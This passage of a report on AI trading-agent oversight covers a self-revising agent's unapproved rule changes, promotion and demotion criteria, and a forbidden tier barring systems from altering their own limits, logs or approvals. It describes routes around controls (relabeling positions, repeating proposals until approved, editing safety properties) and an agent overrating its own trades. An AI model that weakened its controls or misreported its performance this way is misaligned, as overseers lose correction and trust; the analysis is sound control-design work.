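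The operator disagreed with the agent about the market, believing that chip stocks move in cycles and that the right response was to wait for lower prices. That belief was not in the proposals, and the code checks could not weigh it against the agent's argument. Under the second arrangement, both changes would probably have taken effect within minutes.

Zhang doesn't report the account's return, so we can't tell from the study whether the vetoes saved or lost money. The operator didn't write down the reason until September 12, more than two weeks after the second rejection. Once someone has stated such a view, code can enforce part of it as a limit, for example "buy no chip stock within 10% of its highest price this year".

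The operator rejected two of six changes, which is too small a sample to estimate how many of the 56 that followed they would have stopped. The true rejection rate could plausibly be from 10% to 70%, or about 6 to 39 of those 56 changes.

### Fifty-six changes without approval

From the evening of August 27 to October 2, revisions from the nightly review took effect within about two minutes. The operator could also discuss strategies with a separate chat agent, whose proposals still needed approval.

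| | Nightly review, first period | Nightly review, second period | Chat, second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorized changes | Operator, after code checks | Code checks alone | Operator, after code checks |
| Proposals | 6 | 56 | 57 |
| Took effect | 4 | 56 | 53 |
| Rejected by the operator | 2 | – | 1 |
| Replaced by a newer proposal | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The chat agent's proposals came out of conversations with the operator, so many probably reflected what the operator already wanted. The high approval rate in the chat column therefore does not mean the chat agent had better judgment.

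Of the 56 automatic revisions, 32 affected the paper account and 24 the shadow account. Every one rewrote a strategy's thesis, and 49 edited existing rules. The agent moved four stops (the prices that trigger a sale) closer to the market and five further away, so these edits show no steady drift toward more or less risk.

The agent also added 19 rules during this period. The operator removed 11 of them through the chat agent, with a median lag of eight days. A later nightly review deleted two more, leaving at most six. Zhang concludes that human oversight continued, but now came after rule changes instead of before them.

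The 11 removals are weaker evidence than they look. They reflect at most eight separate decisions, because four came from a single episode in which the agent added an options exit rule to four strategies on August 31 and the operator removed it from all of them on September 8. The median lag also depends heavily on that episode. The operator may have removed some rules while reorganizing a strategy, not because the rules were bad. Surviving rules were not necessarily approved, since the agent added some late in the study and the operator may not have reviewed them yet.

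Still, a faulty rule can trade for as long as nobody reviews it. A rule that lost $100 per trading day would lose $600 over six trading days, which a rejection the next morning would have avoided. Requiring approval in advance would also have been practical here. At an assumed five minutes each, reviewing all 56 revisions would have taken less than five hours over five weeks, and the operator was already reviewing a similar number of chat proposals.

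The study can't show which arrangement was safer, because the two periods came one after the other, in different markets, and the operator who judged the proposals also wrote the account of them. With real money at stake, the same person might have been more careful or more inclined to interfere. A loss breaker would have restored human approval after a large enough fall in the account's value, but it never tripped, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

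### Stop-losses that nobody had switched on

The code checks and the freeze did not address a more basic fault. For days, all four of AllPath's live strategies had the status "draft". The monitoring code covers only active strategies, so none of their stop-losses would have triggered a sale, however far prices fell. Every screen displayed the strategies as normal, and the operator eventually found the problem by hand.

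The agent could not have fixed this, because the freeze stopped it from changing a strategy's status. That restriction is still sensible, but it means a person has to be able to see the status. AllPath's screens now put a "not monitored" badge on such strategies and show when the code last checked prices.

The Hygentra outage described earlier had a similar effect, as did a fault at the company that Barton and colleagues studied. In one 48-hour window, 24 of that company's 35 new positions had no protective order because the software had hit a quota and did not retry.

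Zhang lists 20 incidents and defects. Six arose in live operation, and reviewers found 13 others before the code went into use. One of those 13 would have let an old proposal undo a stop-loss the operator had already tightened. The last entry is the freeze, which closed a gap that a reviewer pointed out.

In another live incident, the broker's system returned a success code for orders but no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and marked five single-use rules as spent, although no trade had taken place. The operator found this by reading the journal. AllPath now treats a response with no order number as an error. Barton and colleagues saw the same problem on a larger scale in one of their tests, where 14.9% of the agents' tool calls failed while the connection reported success.

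### Other agents that revise themselves

The closest comparison is Steward, a system that Feng, Lau and colleagues ran for five months on a $100,000 paper account (*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, 2026). Its nine language-model agents researched and traded US stocks without anyone approving the trades. Each quarter, one agent could propose short additions to the instructions of six others. It could not change the risk rules, the order calculations or the instructions of the two agents that enforced discipline.

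Steward produced one proposal in each of two quarterly reviews. The first would have limited purchases when there was strong bad news about the economy. Code withheld it because it was 282 characters long and the limit was 200. The researchers then replayed recorded mornings with and without the addition, and the results differed no more than they did between two runs of the unchanged instructions. Rejecting the proposal therefore did no harm, but that was luck, because it was rejected only for its length. By the next review the researchers had raised the limit to 300, so a 282-character proposal would now pass the length check.

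The second proposal passed the checks and took effect. It told the daily review agent to clearly suggest "take" or "wait" for any stock it had listed as a missed opportunity on three or more evenings. In replays, the agent used this format in 5 of 20 runs, compared with none before the change. But it named no more of the repeatedly missed stocks than before, because its input did not include a count of earlier misses, a problem the checks had not caught.

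Steward also gives a reason to distrust an agent's opinion of its own trades. Its evening agent graded 134 of 163 sales (82%) as correct. Code graded sales separately, counting a sale as correct if the stock did worse than the market over the next 20 days. By that measure, only 42% of the sales the agents had chosen were correct. AllPath's nightly review starts from facts assembled by code, but the model still decides which lessons to draw from them.

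*EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with more freedom, which could rewrite all of its instructions without approval but traded only in simulations of past markets. Using GPT-5-mini, it earned 6.8% in September 2025, compared with 4.9% for an agent with the same tools and fixed instructions. In the turbulent market of April 2025, it lost 6.6%, while the one with fixed instructions lost 4.7%. Results from single months like these can't establish when rewriting helps.

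*Our Trading Bot Rewrites Its Own Rules*, a blog post by a developer named Wilson, describes bots that applied 14 changes to their own settings after 54 logged results, or about one for every four. So few results make it easy to mistake luck for a real pattern. One safeguard blocked a looser entry rule while a bot was losing money. The post promotes Wilson's own software and offers no independent evidence.

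*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment with real money and tighter restrictions. For 21 days, 3,505 agents traded their users' cryptocurrency. The agents chose the trades, but only the users could change settings and strategies.

### Checking what a change does

AllPath's code checks rejected none of the 62 revisions from the nightly review. The checks tested the form of each file and which parts had changed, but not how the agent would trade under the new rules. Such checks can miss edits that greatly change an agent's reasoning. Before the cryptocurrency agents launched, their developers moved a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the instructions to the first, without changing its wording. The share of the agents' recorded reasoning that mentioned the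 fee rose from 3% to 74%.

Checks that test a rule's effects reject far more rules. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), which did not involve trading, agents proposed 2,306 rules for themselves. The system tested the rules on recorded cases or in later use and rejected about 46%. Replaying recorded cases led to 383 of the rejections. In 211 of those, the rule helped with the problem that had prompted it, so a reviewer who looked only at that problem would have accepted it, but it made other behavior worse.

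The two rejection rates are not directly comparable, because the agents and tasks differed. Tests of effects can also be faulty. In one group of runs, the harness had the same kind of error as AllPath's position cap. It set the length of its replays in one unit and measured it in another, so many replays ended before reaching the behavior they were meant to test.

The replay test described earlier would expose AllPath's broken cap if the Nvidia holding grew past 12% of the account during the replay. It would not settle the argument about chip stocks, because past prices include some rallies that continued and others that reversed.

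## What should raise or lower a component's tier?

AllPath's nightly changes began to take effect without approval after only six proposals, two of which the operator had rejected. A firm that writes its rules for such a step in advance can require better evidence. Promotion moves a class of decisions to a tier with less human control, for example from approved action (tier 1) to bounded execution (tier 2), and demotion moves it to a tier with more. A higher tier number doesn't always mean less human control. For example, a component that can no longer adjust its own buying threshold and must propose each change instead is demoted from tier 3 to tier 4.

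### Promotion by decision, demotion by rule

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets different rules for raising and lowering an AI agent's autonomy in professional work. To gain autonomy in a skill, an agent needs a low and falling rate of human corrections, and a person has to authorize the promotion on the record. If the correction rate later rises above a threshold, the system demotes the skill at once, and the agent needs new evidence and a new authorization to regain its autonomy. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, recommends at least three cycles of work before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, but it lets any team member trigger a demotion without formal approval.

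The asymmetry exists because a needless demotion makes the fund miss some trades until someone reviews it, while a mistaken promotion lets a faulty component trade until someone notices. A component must not control its own promotion or demotion, because changing its own tier is a tier 5 action. People decide on promotions, and software outside the component carries out automatic demotions.

### How much does a clean record prove?

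The usual evidence for promotion is a period without failures. If a component fails on a share *p* of days, and the days are independent, the chance of *n* clean days in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the record does not exclude:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean days | Highest daily failure rate not excluded | Failures per year of 252 trading days at that rate |
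|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 65 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 24 |
| 90 | 3.3% | 8 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2 or 3 |

The bound is the highest plausible failure rate, not a forecast. A component with 30 clean days may be flawless, but the record is too short to distinguish it from one that fails about every tenth day. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use the same calculation to criticize the common practice of trusting a software agent after ten clean approvals.

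Counting orders instead of days does not tighten the bound. At 5,000 orders a day, 30 clean days contain 150,000 clean orders, which puts the upper bound at one failure in 50,000 orders. The fund sends that many orders every ten days, so the bound still allows a failure about every ten days.

A record from tier 1 has another weakness, because a person reviewed every order. Taneja and Weber point out that such a record measures the failure rate with review, while the firm needs the rate without it. The firm should therefore count every faulty order that the trader rejected or corrected as a failure. It also has to allow for faults the trader missed. If the trader catches 60% of planted errors, 300 apparently clean orders rule out only failure rates above 1.7%, instead of 1%.

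Restarting the count after each failure can let a bad component through. Taneja and Weber's formula requires 59 clean approvals in a row to rule out a 5% failure rate. But a component that fails exactly 5% of the time will produce such a run after 392 approvals on average. One that fails 10% of the time will take about 5,000 approvals, or 125 trading days at 40 purchases a day. A firm therefore has to judge the whole record, including the runs that ended in failure, just as it has to count discarded backtests.

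### Thirty market days are not thirty tests

The sizes of daily price changes are correlated from one day to the next, even though the changes themselves are nearly uncorrelated. *Scaling and shape of financial returns distributions* (2025) describes how high and low volatility each tend to persist for several days. *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026) reports that extreme price movements still cluster strongly after correcting for the usual intraday pattern. A component that copes with one quiet day will probably cope with the next, so the second day adds little evidence. If 30 days provide only as much evidence as six independent days, the upper bound rises from 9.5% to 39%.

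Clustering also makes a trial more likely to miss a crisis altogether. Suppose a component never fails in calm markets but fails on half of all stressed days, and 13 of the year's 252 trading days are stressed. A 30-day trial would miss all 13 about one time in five if they were scattered at random, but about five times in six if they came in a single block. Whenever the trial missed them, the component would finish with a perfect record. Before promoting the component, the firm should test it on data from past crashes, and can limit the new tier to market conditions that the tests covered.

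### What each trigger detects

A firm can choose from several triggers for demotion, each of which misses some failures. The thresholds below are invented.

| Trigger | Example | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from peak | The account is 5% below its highest value | Large losses from any cause | Faults that happen to make money |
| Drift in inputs | A stock falls 12% in a day, but never moved more than 3% in the training data | A market or data feed unlike those in the tests | Familiar inputs that no longer predict the same outcome |
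| Breached limits | Hard blocks reject five orders in an hour | Oversized orders and some loops | Harm within the limits |
| Missing logs | No order records arrive for a minute | A failure of monitoring | Complete logs with false entries |
| Expired review | The last full test is more than six months old | Approval that rests on old evidence | Failures before the expiry date |
| Changed version | A vendor updates its language model | Evidence that describes a different system | Updates that the vendor does not announce |
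| Human overrides | Traders reject twice as many orders as usual | Poor decisions that people recognize | Faults that inattentive reviewers approve |

Some published designs for other fields use the last two. *Soei* (2026) automatically demotes a coding agent if its results in replayed tests or live use get worse, for example after a model upgrade. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers network operations, patterns of human overrides trigger an automatic review and possibly a demotion.

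Loss from peak is a poor test of whether a strategy has stopped working. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) shows with simulations that even a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 can have widely varying results for years. In a simple model with normally distributed returns and a yearly volatility of 10%, such a strategy first falls 5% below its peak after about four months on average, compared with about three months for a worthless strategy. A 10% threshold distinguishes them better, because the average times are 2.2 years and one year, but it allows twice the loss. A loss trigger is still worth having if the firm tests it (AllPath's loss breaker was untested), because it limits the damage from either strategy.

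Missing logs or an expired review is reason enough to withdraw a component's tier, because the firm no longer has current evidence for it. Unlike a loss, neither shows that the component has failed.

### Alpha Oracle's steps

The open-source trading program Alpha Oracle has explicit criteria for promotion, and users can't skip a step. Alpha Oracle's *Full Autonomous Mode* lists them.

| Step up | Minimum time in the previous mode | Other requirements |
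|---|---|---|
| From simulated trading to approval of every order | None | No tripped circuit breakers |
| To automatic orders of up to $10,000 | 30 days | Sharpe ratio of at least 0.5 and a loss from peak of at most 10% |
| To automatic orders of any size that passes the risk checks | 90 days | The same, plus tested circuit breakers, a recent check that the language models cannot reach the broker, and a typed confirmation |

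The last mode is called "full autonomous", but its automatic orders would still be in tier 2 because the position and loss limits stay on. Users can move to a lower mode instantly and without conditions.

The Sharpe requirement adds little because 30 days, like a short shadow run, is too short to show much about profit. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) explains that the Sharpe ratio is a t-statistic up to scaling. If 0.5 is a yearly figure, it corresponds to a t-statistic of about 0.17 over 30 trading days. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of zero would pass 43% of the time, and one with a true ratio of 1 would pass 57%. The formula in *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) shows that, with normally distributed returns, it takes about 11 years of data to distinguish a ratio of 0.5 from zero at 95% confidence. The technical requirements are more useful, since a user can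 test in minutes whether a circuit breaker works.

Users of the program may also be able to bypass the criteria. *Autonomy Modes*, another page of its documentation, recommends waits of only two weeks and one month, and instructs users to change modes by editing one line of a configuration file and restarting the program. If the program does not check the criteria on restart, that edit bypasses all of them, including the 90-day minimum that the first page describes as unchangeable. A firm should store a component's tier where only authorized staff can change it, and log every change.

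### Permission that depends on conditions

Alpha Oracle's criteria are based on a past period. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, asks whether the evidence still applies today. A genuine test from a calm market no longer supports letting the agent trade alone during a crash. Shajari's system links each permission to the evidence behind it and recalculates the permission when a relevant condition changes. A person sets a ceiling on permissions that the system can't exceed.

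A component's tier depends on both the evidence and how much risk the firm decides to accept. In a trial with a simulated broker, an agent could at first place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market left the conditions of the earlier tests, the system withdrew live trading and let the agent only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000, although the model, its instructions and its credentials had not changed. The system restored the original permission when conditions returned to normal. Given the same evidence, another version with a more risk-tolerant policy kept live trading but capped orders at $5,000.

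The system also rejected orders when an agent tried to use an authorization from before a demotion. Every authorization carries a version number that goes up when the agent's permissions change, so the system could identify the outdated authorization and stop the order before it reached the broker. Without such a check, queued orders could still go through after the component had lost the right to send them.

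Shajari tested the response to a known change, not the ability to detect one, and notes that an unobserved change leaves the old permission in place. The trial also didn't test promotion from a lower starting point. Recovery in the trial was automatic, whereas Weber and Taneja require a new authorization for every return. A trading firm could approve automatic recovery in advance for demotions caused by the market and require a new authorization after a fault in the component. Recovery should be slower than demotion, as Shajari suggests. For example, the firm could demote a component when a volatility index passes 30 and restore it only after five days below 25, so that small movements around 30 don't repeatedly change its tier.

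### ARC's caps for systems that learn

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), which is unrelated to the TrustX framework of the same name, proposes rules for robots. Each permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site, and its highest possible level depends on how the robot learns.

| How the robot learns | Highest level allowed |
|---|---|
| Not at all, or only through controlled updates | A4, limited high autonomy |
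| On site, while working | A3, conditional autonomy |
| From a whole fleet of robots | A2, supervised autonomy, unless each site controls its updates |

The top level, A5, has no qualifying route. A trading firm could apply the same idea by setting larger order limits for a component with fixed weights, or one that it updates by periodic freezing, than for one that learns from every trade.

Learning also makes a clean record harder to build. In the earlier example, the cheapest interval between new versions was about 12 trading days, so no version would run long enough to collect 30 clean days. The firm has to decide how much of the old version's record counts toward the new one, for instance with the replay test described earlier.

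To earn an A3 permission in a care home, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, among other conditions. Eide and Holt say these values are proposals without empirical validation, and the period is probably too short statistically. A robot that completes 400 hours without an intervention could still have a true rate of 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the threshold. Ruling out rates above 0.25 would take 1,200 hours without an intervention.

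If the robot stops meeting the conditions, it drops one level automatically. A near miss suspends its permission even if nobody is hurt. In trading, the closest equivalent to a near miss is an order stopped by a hard block. An attempt to buy 100,000 shares instead of 1,000 costs nothing if the block works, but it is still evidence of a fault.

### When autonomy grows by habit

A component can gain autonomy without anyone promoting it, as when a trader starts approving orders without reading them. Taneja and Weber cite the developers of the agent OpenClaw, who observed that users switch to unattended mode once approval prompts arrive faster than they can read them. A component may also gain autonomy when a temporary increase in a limit becomes permanent because nobody reverses it.

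People also let agents work longer before checking on them. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) cites Anthropic data on the length of its coding agent's turns. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late 2025 and early 2026. Better models may explain much of the increase, and the figure describes only the longest turn in a thousand, so by itself it is weak evidence of habit.

A firm can set an expiry date on every tier and every temporary limit, so that a component returns to its previous tier if nobody renews the permission. Renewal can become a habit, so the firm should require fresh evidence each time, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. It should also compare the recorded tier with the approval logs and reclassify the component if traders now approve its orders without checking them.

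Refusing every promotion does not prevent this growth, because it keeps the number of prompts high. A deliberate promotion with limits is safer than an approval step that nobody takes seriously. In one of Taneja and Weber's experiments, an agent's actions produced 170 interruptions, and a policy that let ordinary commands run unattended would have removed 145 of them. A fund could similarly promote routine orders below $5,000 to tier 2, with a cap on their daily total, so that its traders can focus on larger orders.

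### Demotion in the middle of a crisis

Automatic demotion can give people the most work when they are least able to do it. Suppose a component sends 5,000 orders a day, and a crash causes it to be demoted from tier 2 to tier 1. In the next half hour about 385 orders arrive, and one trader who spends two minutes on each can review 15. The rest expire, including some that would have reduced the fund's risk, or the trader starts approving orders without reading them. *HAIF* has a related problem. It makes a shortage of reviewers a reason for demotion, even though people review every output at its "supervised" level.

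The US aviation regulator, the FAA, warns that automation can reduce a pilot's workload in normal operation but increase it in demanding situations such as failures. It also says that proficiency depends on how often a pilot performs a task. A trader who has not approved orders by hand for a year may similarly be slow at it during a market crash, so the firm should schedule regular practice.

A better response is to demote the component to a state that needs no immediate help. The driving scale makes the same distinction, as shown in *Table 5A-1. Automation Levels* (2025) from Caltrans, California's transportation department. At level 3, the car relies on the driver to respond to a request to intervene, while at level 4 it can manage even if the driver doesn't respond. When something goes wrong, Eide and Holt require robots to secure any object they hold, announce their status, withdraw to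 a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait, in that order.

The fund's equivalent could be to block new orders that add risk, cancel unexecuted ones, keep existing hedges and stop-losses, and alert a trader. The trader then decides about a few positions instead of hundreds of orders. A milder version leaves the component in tier 2 with smaller limits. The fund would have to cut both the maximum order size and the daily total, because otherwise the component could send more orders.

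No single fallback state is safe for every strategy. For a fund that has sold options, the fallback could be a simple program with fixed rules that keeps adjusting the hedge and trades only to reduce risk. The firm should test the fallback before it promotes the component, including with no person responding. The firm also has to consider what other firms will do. Alpha Oracle has a circuit breaker that trips when the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US stocks, rises above 35. If many firms chose the same threshold, their components would all stop buying at once, which could deepen the fall in prices. Different thresholds and gradual cuts in limits would reduce that risk, but no firm can arrange them for the whole market.

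## Why define a tier that is forbidden?

A component that could change its own tier could reverse any demotion. The forbidden tier (tier 5) therefore covers changes to a component's own tier and to the other controls on a trading system. The system may never make or apply such a change, even if a person has clicked "approve".

| Control | Example of a forbidden change | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
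| Limits | Raising the maximum order from 200 shares to 2,000 | A mistake ten times as large |
| Approval rules | Marking its own proposal as approved | A policy change that nobody reviewed |
| Kill switch | Opening a route to the exchange that the switch does not cover | Trading continues after a stop |
| Logs | Deleting the record of a rejected order | A fault that nobody can trace |
| Tier | Moving its orders from tier 1 to tier 2 | Orders that nobody approved |

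"The system" here means all the components together. Suppose a firm calls one agent its "risk manager" and lets it adjust another agent's limits. Neither agent changes its own limits, but the system does. Shajari writes that neither an agent's technical ability nor its assigned role expands the authority people have given it, so the title "risk manager" does not give the agent the right to set limits. The ban permits automatic demotion because demotion follows a fixed rule that people approved and no component can edit.

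### The ban binds the system, not the firm

People still need to change these controls. If a company splits its shares two for one, a $50 share becomes a $25 share, and a limit of 200 shares allows orders of up to $5,000 instead of $10,000. Someone has to raise the limit to 400 shares. A member of the risk staff could propose the new number, a second person could approve it, and software that no component can reach could install it. As with hard blocks, traders should not be able to make the change alone.

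A component may report that the limit has blocked 12 orders since the split, because reporting this does not change the limit. But the approval screen should not have a button for changing the limit in response. Anyone who concludes from the report that the limit should change has to start the separate procedure.

Podala Narasimha proposes a similar rule for AI agents that manage computer systems. In test environments, an agent may delete a running program if a person approves. In the live environment, the software blocks the deletion and tells the agent to submit a proposal for people to review and carry out. The software also stops agents from modifying the part of the system they run in.

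ESMA applies the same principle to outside suppliers. It expects a firm to be able to suspend algorithmic trading without the supplier's consent. A stop that works only if the trading system carries it out would be at least as weak as one that needs a supplier's consent.

### Forbidden, reserved and unrated

Firms can confuse a forbidden action with one that lacks evidence or one that nobody has examined.

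| Status | Meaning | What would change it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | The system may never do it | A decision to redefine the tier | An agent raises its own order limit |
| Reserved | Nobody may use it until evidence supports it | Evidence that meets a set standard | Level A5 in Eide and Holt's scale for robots |
| Unrated | Nobody has assessed it | An assessment | An agent with no stated limits or fallback |

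At level A5, "open autonomy", a robot would work without supervision or operating limits. Eide and Holt define the level but give no way to qualify for it, because they judge that the available evidence cannot yet support it. They call the missing route "a governance feature, not an oversight". This leaves A5 reserved for possible later use, but they do not say what evidence would open it, so a robot maker would find it hard to distinguish the level from a ban.

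Tier 5 is different because a good trading record would not justify allowing it. Such a record shows how a component trades under its controls, but it is weak evidence of how the component would trade if it could rewrite them.

A reserved status would suit policy changes that take effect without approval, as in AllPath's second period. A firm could specify the evidence it would need before allowing such changes, such as reviewers carefully examining and accepting 299 proposals in a row, which would rule out a rejection rate above 1%.

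An unrated component needs an assessment before anyone can say whether it is safe. If a firm records it as reserved, others may assume someone has already examined the evidence. Hsu and colleagues use a separate status, U, which prevents this confusion.

### Silence can look like permission

A list of permitted actions covers only what its authors thought of, so staff who later find an action missing may assume it was overlooked and add it. If the action is explicitly banned, they will know that it was left out deliberately.

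A firm could instead block every action that is not on a list of permitted ones. This default provides most of the protection and covers actions that nobody imagined, but a later edit can weaken it by accident. Suppose staff add a rule that lets a component change any numerical setting for the stocks it trades. The order limit is a numerical setting, so the component could now change that too. Podala Narasimha's example policy refuses actions by default, and every rule that permits an action first checks a separate list of denials. If the order limit were on that list, the component still could not change it under the new rule.

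Relabeling is harder to prevent. In the computer clusters that Podala Narasimha describes, notes attached to an agent's account can determine its access to cloud services. Editing a note looks like routine maintenance but could widen the agent's own permissions. Similarly, a trading component could exceed its position limit of 10,000 shares without changing the limit, by changing how the system counts positions. If the system began subtracting index futures from shares, a fund with 15,000 shares might appear to hold only 8,000 and could buy more.

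The best reply is to classify an action by its effect, whatever its label. Hsu and colleagues do this for autonomy, assigning tiers by how people and agents behave in practice. Classifying by effect needs a boundary, because every sale frees up room under a position limit and nobody wants to forbid sales. A firm can ask whether an action changes the rule or only the quantity the rule applies to. Selling 1,000 shares changes only the quantity, but redefining which holdings count toward the limit changes the rule.

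Some cases remain difficult. A component that switches to a different price feed may be improving its forecasts, but if a loss limit uses the same feed, the switch also changes when the limit takes effect. The firm can avoid the problem by giving its limits their own data.

### One success disproves the ban

It takes a long record to check a claim that a component rarely makes bad trades. A ban is easier to test because every attempt to break it should fail, so one success shows that it doesn't hold. Hsu and colleagues apply this reasoning to platforms on which a bank's staff build many agents. If the bank claims that no agent on the platform can exceed a certain level of autonomy, one agent that does so refutes the claim for the whole platform.

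Staff can test tier 5 by having a component attempt each forbidden change in a copy of the trading system with the same permissions. Failed attempts cannot prove that the ban holds, because a capable agent might find a method that the testers did not try. Hsu and colleagues therefore want a platform's forbidden actions to be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". If the component's credentials do not allow it to write to the file of limits, every direct attempt will fail, and staff can confirm this by checking the credentials. They may also find a conflict, such as an agent that should have read-only access under the policy but has credentials that let it write.

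A ban is harder to apply when it depends on intent, as with market manipulation. Azzutti (2024), in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, notes that EU law recognizes no acceptable level of manipulation and punishes even attempts. But in most jurisdictions, authorities have to prove intent or some other state of mind in the people responsible, which is difficult when a learned model does something nobody planned. Tier 5 requires no such proof, because a breach depends only on whether the limit changed.

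A ban can still have no effect if nobody enforces it, like the account limit at Knight Capital that blocked no orders. Enforcement should therefore sit outside the component the ban restricts. In Podala Narasimha's design, the final check applies even if an agent steals a credential and bypasses the software that normally screens its actions.

The ban is useful even if no component ever tries to break it. It burdens the firm little in that case, because it blocks no trades, and it still provides a clear alarm. A component may reach an order limit during normal work, but it has no legitimate reason to edit that limit, so even one attempt deserves an investigation.

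### An approver could approve away the approvals

It might seem enough to put these changes in tier 4, where a person reviews each one. The case against doing so rests on four premises:

1. A tier 4 proposal takes effect once a person accepts it.
2. People sometimes accept proposals that they should reject.
3. After an ordinary mistake of this kind, the limits, the logs and later reviews can still reveal the fault.
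4. After a mistaken change to the controls themselves, some of those protections are gone.

A system that could propose weaker controls could repeat a proposal until a reviewer approved it by mistake. Suppose it proposes every month to remove the approval requirement for policy changes affecting less than $5,000 of trades, and the reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of the time. The chance of at least one acceptance is 46% within a year and 84% within three years. These figures assume that each decision is independent. In practice, a reviewer might become more suspicious after several identical proposals, or might tire of refusing them.

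People who use the separate procedure can make the same mistake, but they have fewer occasions to make it, and the system does not control when they decide or how the question is worded. If staff reconsider the approval rules twice a year with the same error rate, the chance of a mistake is about 10% a year. AllPath's freeze on authorization followed the same logic.

The best argument for a separate forbidden tier is that an approval gate gives no protection against its own approver. The other arguments are weaker because other controls offer similar benefits. If the rules don't mention an action, a default block can do much of what a named ban would do, and a firm can test any control that it enforces in software.

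### A looser rule should leave a record

Controls often weaken through small changes that each look like routine administration. If a kill switch's loss threshold were an ordinary setting, a component could raise it from $50,000 to $60,000 and leave only one line in a log. If the threshold is in tier 5, someone has to sign a decision to remove it from that tier before any component can change it. That decision has a date and an owner, and an auditor can ask for the reason.

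In the draft by Hsu and colleagues, a firm issues a signed profile that states what an agent may do and what contains it. Removing a critical control also ordinarily voids the profile, so clients and supervisors can no longer rely on it. But a record does not prevent a bad decision, and a firm under pressure from competitors may still loosen a control openly, with all the required signatures.

Tier 5 may also forbid too much. It bars a component from tightening its limits as well as loosening them, which seems perverse in a falling market. But the component loses little, because it can send orders for 100 shares without lowering its 200-share limit. A component that has permission to lower a limit can often raise it too, and a lower limit is not always safer. Zhang exempts orders that close an option position from AllPath's caps on order value, because a control that prevents its operator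 from closing a position is itself a hazard.

The list of forbidden changes could also be too short, and a firm can review it in its yearly self-assessment. If a ban rests only on a lack of evidence, the firm should reclassify the action as reserved and state what evidence would be enough to permit it.

### Could a proof replace the ban?

In *ARYA*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) describe their company's AI system, which has six levels of autonomy. At A3, the system acts after a person approves. At the top level, A6, it may change its own architecture, algorithms and parameters, and the person serves as an auditor.

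Each proposed change goes through five checks: an analysis of the code, a formal proof, authorization by a separate program called the safety kernel, a trial run in isolation and a full set of tests. By the company's timings, the checks take about 11 to 71 seconds in total. For the proof, the system uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. The change passes this check if there is no case in which the changed system would violate a stated safety property. After the five checks, the system introduces the change gradually and reverses it if performance gets worse.

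Formal proof is a serious alternative to human approval. Reviewers miss errors and tests cover only some cases, while a proof covers every case within its assumptions. For a property such as "no order exceeds 2,000 shares", a proof is better evidence than a reviewer's signature. Proofs could therefore become part of the evidence for letting a system apply some policy changes without human approval.

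Proofs are a poor substitute for tier 5, because they cover only the properties that someone has written down. The algorithm described earlier that lost count of its purchases never broke the 2,000-share limit on a single order, so a proof that it obeyed that limit would not have caught the error. A rule such as "does not mislead other traders" is much harder to state in a form that a program can check. And if the system could edit the list of properties, it could pass the check by deleting any property it violated.

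ARYA has its own ban for this reason. According to Dobrin and Chmiel, no part of the system can disable, bypass or modify the safety kernel, and the emergency stop is always available. Level A6 therefore mainly replaces the human approval in tier 4 and leaves the core of tier 5 in place.

Two of ARYA's features would still break the six-tier scale's rules. The system can improve the safety checks its own proposals must pass, if a proof shows that the change preserves the stated safety properties. The bounds on its self-improvement also widen as its track record grows, with no mention of a person approving each change. A short clean record is weak grounds for widening them, as it is for promotion.

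Dobrin and Chmiel are the company's chief executive and chief technology officer. They list seven active industries, and finance is not among them. In defense, where an error can kill, they set the system to A3, although the customer can change the level.

### The AI Act's prohibited class

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also has a forbidden class. It sorts AI systems into four groups by risk.

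| Risk | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Prohibited |
| High | Strict obligations, including an assessment before the system goes on the market |
| Limited | Duties to inform people, for example that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Minimal | No rules |

The prohibited class resembles tier 5 in that good test results do not lift the ban. But the Act's ban applies to companies and their staff, while tier 5 restricts only the trading system, so the firm may still make the same change itself. Azzutti describes the prohibited practices as largely tangential to finance, and the class does not address whether a trading agent may raise its own limits.

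### What Article 14 means for trading

In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA states that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently not a high-risk use under the Act. Azzutti read the Act the same way in 2024. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it does not cover a component merely because that component trades. An AI system that interacts directly with people, such as a broker's chatbot, may still fall into the limited-risk class and have to meet its transparency duties.

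Trading firms still have oversight duties, because MiFID II and RTS 6 require real-time monitoring, automated surveillance and a kill switch. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can monitor a high-risk system, interpret its output, guard against automation bias and interrupt the system if necessary. Azzutti concludes that the two sets of rules have the same basic aim but that the AI Act is more detailed. The Act requires comprehensive documentation of human oversight, while a trading firm has to provide such detail only if an authority asks for it.

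For approved orders, the difference between Article 14 and MiFID II could matter most when it comes to automation bias. A trader who approves orders by reflex is an obvious concern under Article 14, but none of the MiFID II measures that Azzutti describes directly addresses this. A firm that relies on approval therefore has good reason to test its reviewers with planted errors, even though Article 14 does not require it to.

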